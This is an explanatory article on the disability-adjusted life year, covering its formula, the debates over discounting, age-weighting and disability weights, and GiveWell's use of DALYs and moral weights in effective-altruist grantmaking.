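# The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) in effective-altruist cost-effectiveness estimates

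## How a DALY is calculated, and the dispute over discounting and age-weighting

One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to living with an illness or injury. Health agencies use DALYs to compare diseases with very different effects, and economists use them to express the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, as a cost per DALY averted. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where a given sum of money does the most good, adopted the DALY for this purpose. Some funders in the movement calculate directly in DALYs, while others use parts of the measure and assign their own values to deaths at different ages.

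The World Bank wanted such a unit for its 1993 *World Development Report*, on health. According to Homedes (1996), in *The Disability-Adjusted Life Year (DALY)*, the plan was for each country to define a package of essential health services, leaving out any service while a more cost-effective one went unfunded. A count of deaths could not rank the services because it leaves out the benefit of curing blindness or psychosis. The death counts were also unreliable. When Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez added up the deaths claimed for each disease, the sum exceeded the total deaths in each age group by 200 to 300 per cent, according to Fox-Rushby (2002), in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?*.

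In 1993, Murray, at Harvard, and Lopez, at the World Health Organization (WHO), produced the first Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, a consistent set of estimates for more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions. They also introduced the DALY as the unit for adding up those estimates. A companion analysis compared about fifty interventions using DALYs and included a recommendation that governments expand services that cost less than $75 per DALY averted.

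### The basic sum

A DALY total has two parts:

DALY = YLL + YLD

Years of life lost (YLL) equal the number of deaths multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death, taken from a reference life table. Years lived with disability (YLD), in the original method, equal the number of new cases multiplied by their average duration and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). "Disability" here means any departure from good health, even a cold that lasts a day.

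Homedes gives the example of two girls who catch polio at age five, when their remaining life expectancy in the reference table is 77.95 years. One dies at once, which counts as 77.95 YLL. The other lives for the full 77.95 years with a disability of weight 0.5, which counts as 77.95 × 0.5 = 38.98 YLD. The two cases total about 117 DALYs.

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the usual unit in rich countries, counts healthy years gained, while the DALY counts healthy years lost. Its scale is also reversed, with 1 for full health and 0 for death.

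Even in the simple sum of YLL and YLD, the GBD method assumes that people who die early would have spent their lost years in perfect health, whereas YLD is an estimate of how people actually live. *The Construction of the DALY* (Anand and Reddy, 2019) gives the example of a permanent wheelchair user, with a disability weight of one half, who dies of tuberculosis at 40. The YLL formula attributes the loss of a full healthy life expectancy to tuberculosis, although the man would have spent those years in the wheelchair.

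### Murray's four choices

Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the social choices behind the DALY: a standard life table, age weights, severity classes and a discount rate. Homedes adds another choice, to sum health across people, so that two people who lose ten years each count the same as one who loses twenty.

The life table set life expectancy at birth at 82.5 years for women, the level Japanese women had reached, and 80 for men. Murray wanted a death at 40 to count equally in Nairobi and in London. If each country used its own table, the London death would count as more years lost, and a lender who allocated money by DALYs would favor England.

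That is a good reason for comparing how badly off countries are, but a poor one for choosing between programmes within a country. Anand and Reddy point out that someone choosing between interventions in Mozambique needs to know how many years people there can expect to gain. A child who survives malaria at five and lives to 65 has gained 60 years, not the 78 given by the standard life table. Guidance for cost-effectiveness work recommended national life tables in simple cases, but five of the sixteen early studies that Fox-Rushby reviewed appear to have used the standard one, and she warns that this makes their results look better than those of the other studies.

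For severity, Murray defined six classes of disability, each with a weight that a panel of experts chose.

The age weights were more contentious. A year lived at age x counts as

C·x·e^(−βx)

with β = 0.04. The curve starts at zero at birth, climbs to a peak at age 1/β = 25 and then declines slowly. The constant C only scales the curve, so that the world total of DALYs comes out the same with age weights as without. Homedes gives C as 0.16243. Fox-Rushby has 0.16523 for the same version, and the revised GBD study of 1996 used 0.1658, but the differences are too small to matter. With the 1996 value a year at 25 counts as 1.52 years, and Lopez, Mathers and colleagues (2006), in *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors*, calculate that the weight stays above 1 from age 8.4 to age 54.2.

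Murray's main reason for age-weighting was that young children and old people rely on the adults in between, so an illness at 30 also harms people other than the patient. He chose the age-weighting parameter β after consulting a group of public health experts and conducting "an informal polling of the advisory board".

Each lost year is weighted by the age at which the person would have lived it, so a newborn's death counts as the sum of all the weighted years that would have followed, including the heavily weighted ones around 25. With discounting, a newborn girl's death comes to about 33 DALYs. *What values do we need to keep in mind about the DALY?* (2015), a post from Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes giving to effective charities, misread the curve's zero at birth to mean that a newborn's death counts for nothing.

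Discounting had the largest effect. At a rate r, a healthy year t years away counts as e^(−rt) of a healthy year now. At Murray's 3%, a year that is fifty years off counts as 0.22, and over centuries the value of future health shrinks to practically nothing. A death that costs L years then counts as

YLL = (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

At a 3% discount rate, a death in which 80 years of life are lost counts as 30.3 years, and one in which 30 are lost counts as 19.8. Discounting therefore reduces the ratio between the two losses from 2.7 to 1.5. The formula also has a ceiling of 1/r, so at 3% no death can count for more than 33.3 years, however many years are lost, unless age weights raise the figure.

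Murray's full formula multiplies all this together. For a loss of weight D that begins at age a and lasts L years, each year of age x contributes D × C·x·e^(−βx) × e^(−r(x−a)), and the sum over those years is

DALYs = [D·C·e^(−βa) / (β+r)²] × [1 + (β+r)a − e^(−(β+r)L) × (1 + (β+r)(L+a))]

where D is 1 for a death. The two girls with polio show what each layer does. The bottom row of the table holds Homedes's results, and the rows above it follow from the same inputs.

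| Version | Girl who dies at 5 | Girl disabled from 5 (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, no age weights | 77.95 | 38.98 |
| 3% discounting only | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 3% discounting and age weights | 35.85 | 17.92 |

Discounting reduces the calculated loss by three-fifths. Age-weighting then increases it slightly, because most of a five-year-old's highly weighted years are still to come.

### Anand and Hanson's critique, and the reply

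The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson published the best-known critique, *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997). They argued that the measure's conceptual and technical basis was flawed and that the implications of both age-weighting and discounting were unacceptable.

Anand and Hanson started from the principle that a year of life has the same value whoever lives it. They argued that if a year at 30 counts for more because other people rely on adults of that age, the same reasoning would justify weighting by occupation, income and productivity, which also affect how much others lose when someone falls ill. Yet nobody proposed to weight a doctor's year above a labourer's. They also distrusted the evidence for age-weighting, part of which came from 116 people from developing countries who had attended a tuberculosis course and given their views on preventing deaths at different ages.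 Anand and Hanson questioned whether anyone could tell if the answers reflected the worth of a year at each age or only the respondents' ideas about earnings. If respondents also had in mind that old people are more often ill, the DALY would count disability in old age twice.

They saw no reason why the size of a loss should depend on when the illness happens or when someone calculates it. They made one exception, for the chance that future generations will not exist, which would justify only a very small discount rate.

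Anand and Hanson's broadest criticism was that the DALY's proponents had confused measuring the burden of disease with allocating resources. Deciding how to allocate resources takes more than knowing how much ill health there is. It also takes other information, such as who is already badly off and what other resources they have. Anand and Hanson argued that a planner who simply minimises total DALYs ignores this information and so produces an inequitable result.

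Replying in the same journal that year, Murray and Arnab Acharya argued that age weights are not unfair between persons, because everyone who lives a full life passes through every age, which is not true of incomes or occupations. They also argued that the weights reflect priorities that societies legitimately have. The first argument does answer the question "why stop at age?", but it fits poorly with a measure of premature death, because the people whose lost years make up the YLL died before passing through every age.

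*To Discount or Not to Discount?* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) quotes them calling the 3% discount rate "entirely arbitrary", a compromise between the lowest rate that economists who reason from the return on capital would accept and the highest that people worried about sacrifice by the present generation would accept.

Lopez and colleagues recalculated the global disease burden for 2001 with and without discounting and age-weighting. The order of the leading causes changed little, because diseases differ so much in how many people they kill or disable. The adjustments had a considerable effect on how much each age group counted. In low- and middle-income countries, adding age weights to discounted DALYs cut the share of the burden among people over 60 from 21% to 13%. Discounting also raised the share of the world total that came from years lived with disability (YLD) from just over a quarter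 to 36–38%. Undiscounted totals gave more weight to malaria, measles and deaths around birth.

### The case for discounting health

The main argument for discounting rests on investment returns, not impatience. Suppose a charity has $1 million and can avert a DALY for $100, this year or any later year. It can avert 10,000 DALYs now, or invest the money at 3% for a year and then avert 10,300. If a healthy year counts the same whenever someone lives it, waiting is better. The same reasoning applies every year, so the charity never spends anything. Discounting health at the same 3% removes the gain from waiting.

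Murray and Acharya relied on a related argument, which they called "the only strong argument for discounting". Eradicating a disease prevents cases in every future year. If those years never end and all count equally, the benefit is infinite, and every health budget in the world should go to eradication and research, leaving nothing for present patients.

Fleurbaey and Zuber think that both arguments fail, although they themselves favour a little discounting. In the postponement puzzle, the cost and the health benefit have to be put in the same units before they can be compared. If the right discount rate is 3% for money and 1% for health, the money value of a healthy year must be rising by about 2% a year, as people grow richer and care more about their health. Delay then raises the money value of the benefit by roughly 2% a year in the long run, but discounting reduces it by 3%, so delay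 eventually stops being worthwhile.

This works for any positive rate on health. At a rate of exactly zero the puzzle comes back, and they admit it. Their answer there is that a planner who keeps postponing leaves the living worse and worse off compared with people to come, and at some point a planner who cares about the worse-off will start giving present health priority, which amounts to discounting. The answer is sound, but it saves only a planner who lets the rate move. They list the puzzle as a serious drawback of a rigid zero. (The charity's fixed price of $100 is doing some work as well. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that health may cost more to improve as people become healthier.)

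The eradication argument is weaker, and two replies answer it without using a discount rate. According to Giving What We Can, Toby Ord and Robert Wiblin object that the argument makes the wrong comparison. If one research programme does not find an HIV vaccine, somebody else probably will some years later, so the programme's benefit is the finite number of cases prevented in those years. Fleurbaey and Zuber similarly argue that the last dollar spent on eradication brings success only slightly closer, and that one can weigh this gain against the patients the dollar would otherwise treat.

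What rate would they choose? In their model a person's well-being is length of life multiplied by the utility of what the person consumes, and society gives extra weight to people with less well-being. The discount rate for health is then

a·g_l + (a − 1)·g_u

where g_l is the growth rate of longevity, g_u the growth rate of the utility of consumption, and a the strength of the aversion to inequality. With a = 1 the rate is just the growth of longevity. World life expectancy went from 34 years in 1913 to 70 in 2012, or about 0.7% a year, and they expect slower growth from here. With no aversion to inequality the rate turns negative, because richer people in the future would get more out of each extra year. They judge the move from 3% to zero "probably a good move" and suggest testing results at about 1%. At that rate a loss of 80 years counts as 55 and a loss of 30 years as 26, a ratio of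 2.1.

### What GBD 2010 changed

Before the 2010 round of the GBD study, the team consulted a group of philosophers and economists that included Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, both prominent in effective altruism. It then dropped discounting and age weights. The team argued that a year of healthy life matters equally to population health whenever someone lives it, and that people should consider fairness and other concerns openly when making decisions, rather than build them into the measure. It responded to the eradication argument in the same way. In doing so, the team largely conceded Anand and Hanson's distinction between measuring and allocating, and Anand and Reddy believe that the 1997 critique prompted the change.

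The team also built a new reference life table from the lowest death rate observed for each age group in any country of more than five million people. It gives both sexes a life expectancy at birth of 86.0 years. Anand and Reddy object that a common table undercounts the years women lose, because women outlive men in nearly every country, by about six years in Japan, and part of the gap is biological. The GBD team answered that society has no reason to aim lower for men's health, and that a separate table would hide men's extra deaths. The old formula set women's life expectancy at birth 2.5 years above men's, but discounting and age weights shrank that gap to 0.1.

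The last change was to how YLD is calculated. The old method took new cases and counted all their future disability in the year of onset. Since 2010 the study has used prevalence, multiplying the number of people living with a condition in a given year by its disability weight (Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015, *The evolution of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY)*). The girl whom polio disables at five now adds 0.5 to the total in each year she lives, instead of adding everything in the year she fell ill. The girl who dies still adds all her lost years at once, so a single year's total combines the disability people live with that year and the future years lost to that year's deaths.

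The effect was large for child deaths. A newborn girl's death counted as about 33 DALYs under the old formula and counts as 86 under the new one. The DALYs for an adult death also rose, but by less. Under the old life table, a woman of about 38 had another 45.9 years to live, which discounting and age-weighting reduced to 25 DALYs. A newborn girl's death therefore counted as 1.3 times hers, and it counts as 1.8 times hers on the same table without the two adjustments.

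Anyone comparing DALY figures across years has to check which version of the calculation they use. The WHO page *Health statistics and information systems* records that the 1990 study used both discounting and age-weighting, the 2001–2002 round kept only discounting, and the 2004 update used both again. The rounds since 2010 have used neither, and WHO has also dropped both.

The GBD team's decision did not bind cost-effectiveness analysts, who still usually discount at 3%. Every early DALY study in Fox-Rushby's review that stated a rate used 3%, although four left out the age weights. The US Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine recommended 3% for both costs and health effects, and recommended testing how much the results depend on that rate. Lopez and colleagues used the same rate in their work on priorities for disease control. A programme that prevents deaths at age five for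 $3,000 each costs about $100 per DALY with 3% discounting and about $38 without it.

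## How disability weights are measured, and what they leave out

A disability weight converts a year of illness into a fraction of a year lost to death, so any comparison between saving lives and improving them depends on it. The first weights came from experts. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026), Murray used six severity classes that reflected how far a condition limited people in activities such as work, education, recreation and having children.

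### The person trade-off

For the 1996 revision of the GBD study, a small group of health professionals switched to the person trade-off, which measures severity by how many people in one condition a respondent would exchange for people in another. Most of the group came from high-income countries, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026). They valued 22 conditions this way and assigned weights to the rest by analogy.

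Each panel member answered two questions about a condition such as blindness. The life-extension question was whether to give an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people or to N blind people. If the two options seemed equally good, the weight was 1 − 1,000/N. The cure question was whether to give 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life or N blind people a year of sight. If those options seemed equally good, the weight was 1,000/N. The panel had to make the two weights match.

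Suppose a panel member thinks that a year of a blind person's life is worth as much as a year of anyone else's. She answers N = 1,000 to the life-extension question, which gives blindness a weight of 0. She also thinks that restoring the sight of 5,000 people for a year is as good as giving 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life, which gives a weight of 0.2. The protocol required the two weights to match. To keep the 0.2, she would have had to change her first answer to N = 1,250 and accept that an extra year of life for 1,250 blind people is only as good as one for 1,000 healthy people.

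In *The value of DALY life*, Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected that this forced people to devalue disabled lives against their own ethical beliefs, and that the resulting weights were artefacts of the procedure. They had seen the method at a training workshop in Rotterdam in 1998 and polled 11 other participants afterwards. The Dutch organisers, Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, complained that the poll had left them out. Arnesen and Nord replied that trainers were the wrong people to ask about the experience of being trained. But the organisers conceded the main technical point, that the two questions are different and so the answers need not agree. By May 1999 Murray and his colleagues had proposed a new approach.

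### Asking who is healthier

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reports the surveys for GBD 2010, which asked the general public a much simpler question: which of two people described to them was healthier? The researchers reduced 1,160 consequences of disease and injury to 220 health states and described each briefly in everyday words, usually without naming the disease. The migraine description, reprinted in *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* (2026), mentions throbbing head pain and nausea that sometimes confine the person to bed.

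Interviewers questioned 13,902 people in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online. Each household respondent compared 15 random pairs from a list of 108 health states. The list included only conditions that could plausibly last a lifetime, so that respondents would not judge an illness to be mild because it was short.

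The team then had 379,492 answers of the form "A is healthier than B", and needed to turn them into distances. Their premise was that people disagree about two states of similar severity and agree about two that are far apart. A probit regression makes this exact:

P(a respondent picks A as healthier than B) = Φ(a − b)

Here a and b are the positions of the two states on a scale of health, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If respondents split evenly between A and B, the distance between the two states is zero. If 69% pick A over B, the distance is 0.5. If 69% also pick B over C, the model places A and C one unit apart and predicts that 84% will pick A over C.

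The model estimates how much worse one health state is than another from how often people agree on which is worse, but they can agree even when the difference is small. Nearly everyone may agree that slight deafness with ringing in the ears is worse than slight deafness without it, even if the ringing adds little. Comparisons with all the other states bring the two estimates closer together, but those comparisons also measure agreement.

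### The anchor

The regression ranks the health states and estimates the relative distances between them, but it does not place zero or death on the scale, because no respondent had compared any state with dying. Without those two points, a state's weight could be 0.02 or 0.2.

To fix the scale, the team added questions about population health equivalence to one of the four versions of the web survey, covering 30 of the health states. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015), which reused the survey in Europe, describes the format. Respondents compared two programmes and said which had produced the greater health benefit. One prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness. The other prevented 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 people, a number chosen at random, from getting a lifelong but non-fatal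 condition. If respondents would be evenly split when the second programme helps N people, the implied weight is 1,000/N, so an even split at 5,000 gives a weight of 0.2.

Salomon and colleagues then fitted a straight line relating the probit positions of these states to the log odds of their implied weights, ln(w/(1 − w)). They used that line to calculate the weights of all 220 states, including the 190 for which nobody had answered a question about death.

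A different regression line would keep the health states in the same order but change how much each counts relative to death. If it halved the odds for every state (the weight divided by one minus the weight), a weight of 0.5 would drop to 0.33, and a weight of 0.05 to 0.026. A programme that spares 1,000 people a year in the milder state would then avert 26 DALYs instead of 50, while a programme that prevents deaths would avert as many as before. Every ranking of bed nets against cataract surgery, for example, therefore depends on the line's two coefficients.

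The evidence for those coefficients is thinnest at the mild end of the scale. The questions compared at most ten cases of illness with one death, so none directly tested a weight below 0.1. Yet 58 of the 220 states (26%) have weights below 0.05, so one year lost to death counts for more than 20 years lived in any of them. These weights depend on the assumption that the fitted line holds beyond the range of the questions.

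### Old and new weights, and agreement between countries

Acute schizophrenia (0.76) and severe multiple sclerosis (0.71) had the highest weights on the new scale. The new weights correlated at 0.70 with the older ones for comparable conditions, but some changed substantially. Blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20 and infertility from 0.18 to about 0.01, while untreated epilepsy rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and acute low back pain from 0.06 to 0.27. Opioid dependence received a weight of 0.64, compared with an older weight of 0.25 for all illicit drug use disorders. Salomon and colleagues suspect that the wording partly explains this last figure, because the descriptions of drug disorders named drug use as the cause and may have prompted moral disapproval.

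They took more confidence from the agreement between countries. People in very different places seem to rank illnesses in much the same order. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except Bangladesh's, at 0.75. The pool includes the survey being compared, which raises the correlations somewhat, but the web survey and the Tanzanian survey, whose respondents had the most and the least education, also correlated with each other at 0.89.

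The household surveys had no questions about death, as Salomon and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show whether respondents would all trade illness against death at the same rate. The 0–1 scale therefore comes entirely from web volunteers, 93% of whom had higher education and 44% of whom lived in the United States. There is also some evidence against a universal set of weights. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, derived weights in Lavender Hill, a poor community in Cape Town. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap* reports that these differed significantly from the GBD 2010 set.

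### The 2013 revision

Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, bringing the total to 60,890. The old and new weights correlated at 0.992 for the 185 health states whose descriptions stayed the same. The weights also hardly depended on whether respondents imagined a state lasting a week or a lifetime (a correlation of 0.981), which supports multiplying the same weight by any duration.

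The team also rewrote 30 descriptions of health states after critics pointed out omissions and inconsistencies. Respondents in the new surveys saw either the old or the new wording of a state, and a difference of a few words could change a weight sixfold.

| Health state | 2010 weight | 2013 weight | What the new wording added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 | Difficulty communicating and relating to others |
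| Treated spinal cord lesion below the neck | 0.047 | 0.296 | Incontinence |
| Treated spinal cord lesion at the neck | 0.369 | 0.589 | Incontinence |
| Migraine | 0.433 | 0.441 | Nothing |
| Primary infertility | 0.011 | 0.008 | Nothing |

The 2010 uncertainty interval for complete hearing loss ran from 0.020 to 0.052, so the new value is four times its upper limit. Such intervals reflect the choice of respondents and the differences between surveys, but not how the health states are worded, which may matter more in a cost-effectiveness estimate.

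The new surveys also repeated the anchoring questions, but Haagsma and colleagues judged the answers unusable. They had expected many more people to favour the disease-prevention programme when it helped 10,000 people than when it helped 1,500. The share rose by only 12 percentage points among people with the least education and 19 among those with the most. It also varied little between mild and severe conditions. Such a pattern would appear if many respondents were answering at random. The team kept the 2010 anchor, so the trade-off between death and illness for the whole GBD study still depends on a small number of answers from volunteers in 2010–11.

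Nobody has found an obvious replacement. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, included "full health" and "being dead" among the states people compared, which removes the need for a separate anchoring question. But almost everyone will call a living person healthier than a dead one, and such near-unanimous answers give a probit model little information about how far apart the states are. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (2024) took its anchor from the GBD 2013 weights, on the grounds that web surveys of the public give poor anchoring data.

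The GBD study still uses these results. The GBD 2021 estimates in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* (2025) use weights from the same nine countries and open web survey. According to *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study*, the study's weights for migraine and tension headache in August 2026 were 0.441 and 0.037, the same as in 2013.

### Health or welfare

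The weight for infertility fell because respondents had to say which of two people was healthier, and most will not judge a woman less healthy because she cannot have children, however much she minds. Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than welfare. They expected judgements of health to vary less between societies, because the effect of an illness on welfare depends on insurance, family support and personal preference. They also pointed out that governments give health a special status, with provisions on it in 135 national constitutions.

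The choice matters a great deal to a funder. At the old weight, sparing 100 women 30 years of infertility each averted 540 DALYs, more than six newborn deaths at 86 DALYs each. At the 2013 weight, it averts 24, less than a third of one death. The 2013 weight is adequate for a health ministry that wants a table of diseases, but a donor who cares how people's lives go has to count the rest of the harm separately or use a broader unit, such as the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which measures life satisfaction.

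The line between health and welfare also varies by condition. Turner and colleagues write that the weights are not meant to represent social or emotional health, but the weight for complete deafness rose from 0.033 to 0.215 when the description mentioned trouble relating to other people. The description of infertility got no such addition, so part of the gap between the weights for deafness and infertility comes from an editorial decision about which social effects to include.

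Researchers also disagree about who should judge how bad a condition is. The GBD respondents were mostly imagining the conditions they compared, and people who live with a disability often report that it is less bad than outsiders suppose. Turner and colleagues give the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of paraplegia, which distresses people greatly at first but less as they adapt and their attention moves to other things. Salomon and colleagues reply that patients know their own condition but not the others on the list, and that adaptation could hide a real loss of health. That reply works if the weight measures health, since someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair still cannot walk, but not if an analyst uses the weight to measure how much a cure would improve the person's life. Dipnall, Rivara and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric disability weights following injury based on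 patient-reported data*, base their weights for injured children on patients' reports.

The scale also stops at 1, so no state can count as worse than death. QALYs allow negative values for such states, but the GBD method rules out any equivalent because its log-odds step turns every position, however extreme, into a number between 0 and 1. This limit can be defended for a measure of health, on the view that a dead person has no health left to lose. It is much harder to accept for a measure of welfare, because it means that relieving the worst agony for a year can never avert more than one DALY, and that prolonging a life in agony always counts as a gain.

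### Does the DALY discriminate against disabled people?

The GBD study counts a disabled person's death in full when it measures the burden of disease. A man who uses a wheelchair and dies of tuberculosis at 40 adds as many YLL as any other man who dies at that age.

Ranking treatments by DALYs averted can disadvantage patients with existing disabilities. Suppose two patients would each live 40 more years if treated, and one has a spinal cord injury, with a disability weight of 0.296, that the treatment will not change. Saving her averts 40 YLL but adds 40 × 0.296 = 11.8 YLD, so it averts a net 28.2 DALYs, compared with 40 for the other patient. A planner who can treat only one and wants to avert the most DALYs will choose the patient without the injury, even if the injured woman would live 16 years longer than the other patient.

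Essink-Bot and colleagues, in their reply to Arnesen and Nord, said that the weights describe the severity of conditions and not the worth of people. They argued that if blindness had a weight of zero, preventing or curing it would count as no health gain, which would discriminate against disabled people. They are right that the weights have to be above zero. But they were defending the use of weights to value a cure, and the complaint is about using them to decide whose life to save. Arnesen and Nord could also quote Murray and Acharya, who wrote in 1997 that people prefer, after deliberation, to extend healthy lives.

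The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord defend the maximising rule itself. In *Rationing and rationality* (2013) and *Bubbles under the Wallpaper* (2016), they argue that every system for setting health priorities must have at least one of four bad consequences: discrimination against disabled people, a preference for earlier death, pointless violations of autonomy, or circular preferences.

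An example with invented numbers shows how the four are connected. A hospital can save only one patient. Ana could live 41 years with her disability or, with a different treatment, 40 years without it. Ben, who has no disability, could live 40.5 years.

- If disability must not count against Ana, her 41 years beat Ben's 40.5.
- Ben's 40.5 healthy years beat Ana's 40 healthy years, because he would live longer.
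- Ana would gladly give up a year to be rid of her disability, so for her 40 healthy years beat 41 disabled ones.

Each option is worse than one of the others. To avoid this cycle, the hospital has to count the disability against Ana, prefer the patient who would die sooner, or overrule Ana about her own treatment when doing so benefits nobody else.

Beckstead and Ord think that discrimination is the least bad of these. They reject lotteries and appeals to patients' rights because, they argue, both lead back to circular preferences. Davies (2019), in *Bursting bubbles?*, agrees that the problem is real but denies that the principle against discrimination causes it. Ana's case partly supports him, since the preferences are circular only if all three judgements are kept, and logic alone doesn't show that the first is the one to drop.

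Another rule drops the second. An analyst can count every added year of life in full, regardless of who lives it, and use disability weights only to credit cures. If Ana's disability has a weight of 0.296, saving and curing her scores 51.8 (40 years plus 11.8 for the cure), saving her without the cure scores 41, and saving Ben scores 40.5. This ranking is not circular, and Ana's disability does not lower her priority. The drawback is that the hospital passes over Ben for a patient who ends up just as healthy and dies six months sooner, because she had more to gain. A planner could reasonably prefer that to a rule that puts disabled patients last when treatments are scarce.

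## How GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and others turn DALYs into grants

Toby Ord, one of the philosophers whom the GBD team consulted, argues that donors who ignore the cost per DALY waste most of the good their money could do. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) uses estimates for 108 health interventions from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2). The interventions averted between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. Money moved from the least effective intervention to the most effective would do about 15,000 times as much good, and money moved from the median to the most effective would do about 60 times as much.

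Ord wrote that reasonable choices about disability weights, discounting and age weights can change a DALY total by as much as a factor of two, but that this hardly matters when programmes differ by a factor of a hundred. He added that even if the estimates were wrong, and the best interventions were only a tenth as good as they looked and the worst were ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

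At least one DCP2 estimate was too low by a factor of almost 100. In 2011 GiveWell, a US organisation that researches charities and directs donors' money to them, spent months trying to reproduce the figure for treating children with intestinal worms. That figure, $3.41 per DALY, was the second-best in the volume. According to GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, the calculation contained five errors, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY.

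Nearly all the benefit had come from curing one symptom, a mild cognitive impairment in children with roundworm. Someone had swapped two disability weights in the published GBD table, so a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points had a weight of 0.463 instead of 0.024. The spreadsheet also counted every child at risk of the symptom as having it, and used a count per million children as the count for a group of about 209,000. In Latin America, these two spreadsheet errors raised the share of affected schoolchildren from 0.23% to about 22%.

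The correction lowers deworming from 293 DALYs per $1,000 to 3, which is below the median on Ord's list. GiveWell thought this was too harsh and put the cost at $30 to $80 per DALY. An error that makes a programme look cheaper also raises its rank, so overestimates of cost-effectiveness tend to appear near the top of the list. Hundredfold errors among the leading entries would eliminate Ord's 60-fold gap between the median and the best, though not the 15,000-fold gap between the best and the worst.

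The mistake went uncorrected for five years, even though many people cited the figure. In *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*, GiveWell blames this partly on the unit, because hardly anyone can compare a cost per DALY with what they know about a disease. A worm specialist would have doubted that a fifth of Latin American schoolchildren had a severe mental impairment, but did not doubt "$3.41 per DALY" in the same way. Nick Beckstead replied in the comments that gut feelings are even harder to check than spreadsheets, and that GiveWell could publish its own calculations. GiveWell agreed, and its models are now public.

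### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell had already written, in an August 2008 blog post called *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, that the DALY was not its central metric and probably never would be. GiveWell's *DALYs and disagreement* gives donors' different values as the main reason. Suppose surgeons can repair a fistula, a childbirth injury that causes incontinence, for $450, and vaccination prevents a child's death for $200. One of GiveWell's founders thought a fistula worse than death, and a donor who agrees with him may prefer the surgery. But DCP2's summary tables listed only $136 per DALY for surgical services and $7 for vaccination, so such a donor could not work out what the money would buy.

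A grantmaker needs some way to rank bed nets against cash transfers. By 2017 GiveWell was using a single scale of "moral weights" to do this. It now uses the scale to guide its grants, and it directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell, 2026).

GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. On this scale, averting a newborn's death counts as 84, a five-year-old's as 134, a 40-year-old's as 86, and the death of someone over 80 as 12. Averting one year lived with disability (YLD) counts as 2.3.

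GiveWell derived the 2.3 from its values for averting deaths. For each age from 10 upwards, it divided the value of averting a death by the average number of years the person had left, and then averaged the results. For example, an adult who dies of malaria loses about 32 years of life, and GiveWell values averting that death at 73, or 2.3 per year. GiveWell left out children under 10 because it gives averting their deaths a lower value per remaining year, which would have lowered the average.

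Two simplified examples show the weights at work:

- A malaria programme prevents 100 deaths at an average age of one. Each counts as 127, so the programme produces 12,700 units.
- A clubfoot programme cures 100 children who have the condition in both feet, and the benefit lasts 50 years. With a disability weight of 0.237, it produces 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3 = 2,725 units.

If the two programmes cost the same, the malaria programme does 4.7 times as much good. GiveWell took the 0.237 from a condition it considers comparable to clubfoot.

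GiveWell sets the value of preventing a child's death separately from the value of preventing a YLD, so its weights can rank preventing a lifelong disability above preventing a death. For a baby who would live 65 years with a spinal cord injury at the neck (disability weight 0.589), preventing the injury scores 65 × 0.589 × 2.3 = 88 units, slightly more than the 84 for preventing a newborn's death. A plain DALY count could not produce this ranking, because no disability weight exceeds 1. GiveWell's full models discount later benefits, which would lower the 88, but its weights still give preventing lifelong disability far more value, relative to preventing newborn deaths, than the GBD does.

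### Where the weights come from

GiveWell first set its weights by combining the personal values of its staff. In early 2019 the weights were 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, the 1,820 respondents valued saving lives more highly than earlier extrapolations had suggested, and consistently gave priority to children under five. GiveWell raised both weights to 100.

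The survey answers were hard to interpret. About 38% of respondents chose to save children's lives however much cash the alternative programme gave out, up to $10 million, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*. Taken literally, those answers would greatly inflate the value of a life. They might also reflect a wish to look good to the interviewer, or a refusal to put a price on a child. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes several ways it tried to reduce such effects in new pilots in Kenya and India. None made the answers more consistent. The Kenyan results resembled those of 2019, and about a quarter of respondents still refused any trade. That makes confusion a less likely explanation, but funders still can't tell from these results how to convert a refusal into a number.

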